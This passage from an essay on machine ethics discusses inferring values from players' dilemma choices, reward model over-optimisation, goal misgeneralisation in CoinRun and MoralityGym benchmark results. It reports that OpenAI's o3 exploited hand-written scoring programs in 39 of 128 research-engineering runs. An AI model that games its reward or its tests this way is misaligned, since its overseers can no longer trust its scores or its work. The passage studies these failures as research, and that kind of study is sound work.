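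Visitors to the Moral Machine, for example, favoured people of high status. Even a perfect measurement of this preference would only show what the visitors prefer. To conclude that a car ought to spare an executive instead of a homeless person, a designer needs another premise, such as "cars ought to do what most people want". Collecting more choices can't prove that premise, because even if everybody endorsed it, that would only be another fact about what people want.

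The argument seems correct, but it also applies to the alternatives. A designer who writes rules, or picks a formula and its weights, relies on moral premises that no data can prove, and often only on his own judgment. The people who will live with a machine arguably have a better claim than he does to influence how it behaves. Their choices can also reveal considerations that a designer missed, such as whether a pedestrian is standing or kneeling. If many people judge a case independently, their agreement may be some evidence of the right answer, although a shared prejudice would mislead them all.

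These reasons support using the players' choices as evidence but letting a stated principle overrule them, such as the German ethics commission's rule against distinctions by personal features. Somebody has to choose and defend the principle, and should also be able to explain why the choices deserve weight in the cases it doesn't cover.

### What training does with the error

Training can lead agents to act where an inferred reward is inaccurate, because it searches for policies with high scores, and a policy can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good and the model misjudges each by a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top-scoring policy will typically score about 3.2 points above average, entirely because of error. Further training can also raise the reward model's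 score while making the agent worse by the true standard, which is called over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, fitted smaller reward models to its choices between pairs of answers, and then selected or trained for answers that the smaller models scored highly. With enough optimisation, the smaller models' scores kept rising while the large model's score rose and then fell. When a program generated many answers and kept the one with the highest learned score, the true score approximately followed

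d(a − bd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write, and a and b are constants for each reward model. The true score peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline.

The overfitting in the Ethical Decision Head (2026) followed a similar pattern. More capable agents also exploit flawed scores. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring program in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research-engineering tasks. People had written those scoring programs by hand, and a score inferred from players' choices would probably be easier to exploit.

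An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward when two goals coincide throughout training. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs past obstacles to a coin at the far end of each level. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made this much rarer.

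Dilemma games can cause the same failure, much as they can teach an agent that imitates players to rely on the wrong cue. More varied scenarios might prevent it, but better inference of players' values wouldn't.

### Agents with a known ranking of norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether standard training methods produce agents that follow a moral standard when nobody has to infer it. The benchmark has 98 trolley-style environments, each on a small grid where the agent can move, pull levers that redirect trolleys, and push people, animals or robots. The agent gets 100 points for reaching its own goal, loses 100 if it is harmed, and receives a small penalty for each step. This task reward ignores harm to anyone else.

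A separate "morality chain" ranks the norms that apply. The researchers chose the rankings from work in psychology and philosophy, not from players' choices. For each norm, an agent scores between 0 and 1, and the overall score is a weighted average. The weights are so unequal that a slight improvement on a higher norm outweighs perfect compliance with all the lower ones. With two norms, they are 200 and 1 in the researchers' main example, where a trolley is heading for five people:

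| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person in the way | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When avoiding personal harm ranks first, saving two lives with the lever raises the score by only 0.002. Such a small increase follows from a strict ranking, but it means an agent can score well even when people die needlessly.

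The researchers trained four kinds of agent. Two used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. One of these had only the task reward, and the other also lost points for violating norms, a form of reward shaping. The other two agents used PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which try to maximise the task reward while keeping moral violations below a limit. These are some of the average scores:

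| Top norm and scenario | Random actions | PPO, task reward only | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPO with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest people harmed, one lever | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| Fewest people harmed, a complex track layout | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 |
| No personal harm to people, pushing only | 0.508 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.889 |
| No personal harm to people, with pushing, a lever and self-sacrifice | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |

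The agent trained only on the task reward did worse than random actions in 12 of the 14 reported combinations of ranking and scenario. In the lever scenarios, it probably learned to go straight to its goal, whereas a random agent occasionally pulls a lever. PPO-Lagrangian, which is designed to respect limits, did worse than random in 13. The researchers set its limit on violations at zero, which may be impossible to meet when every option harms somebody.

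Shaping produced the highest score in all 14. This is encouraging for designers who know what they want an agent to avoid and can say how much it matters. But the random agent scored 0.955, which is a reason not to read too much into high scores on rankings that put personal harm first.

Rosen and colleagues also used the same rankings for training and scoring, so the shaped agent was never tested with a learned reward that differed from the true one. The reported results don't test for goal misgeneralisation either, because the agents seem to have been trained and scored in the same scenarios. Researchers could use the environments to study both problems by having people play them, inferring a ranking from part of their play, and training agents on it. They could then test whether the agents do what the players say they would want on altered tracks. But they would need a looser scoring rule,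 because a strict ranking can't represent a player who thinks two norms are equally important.
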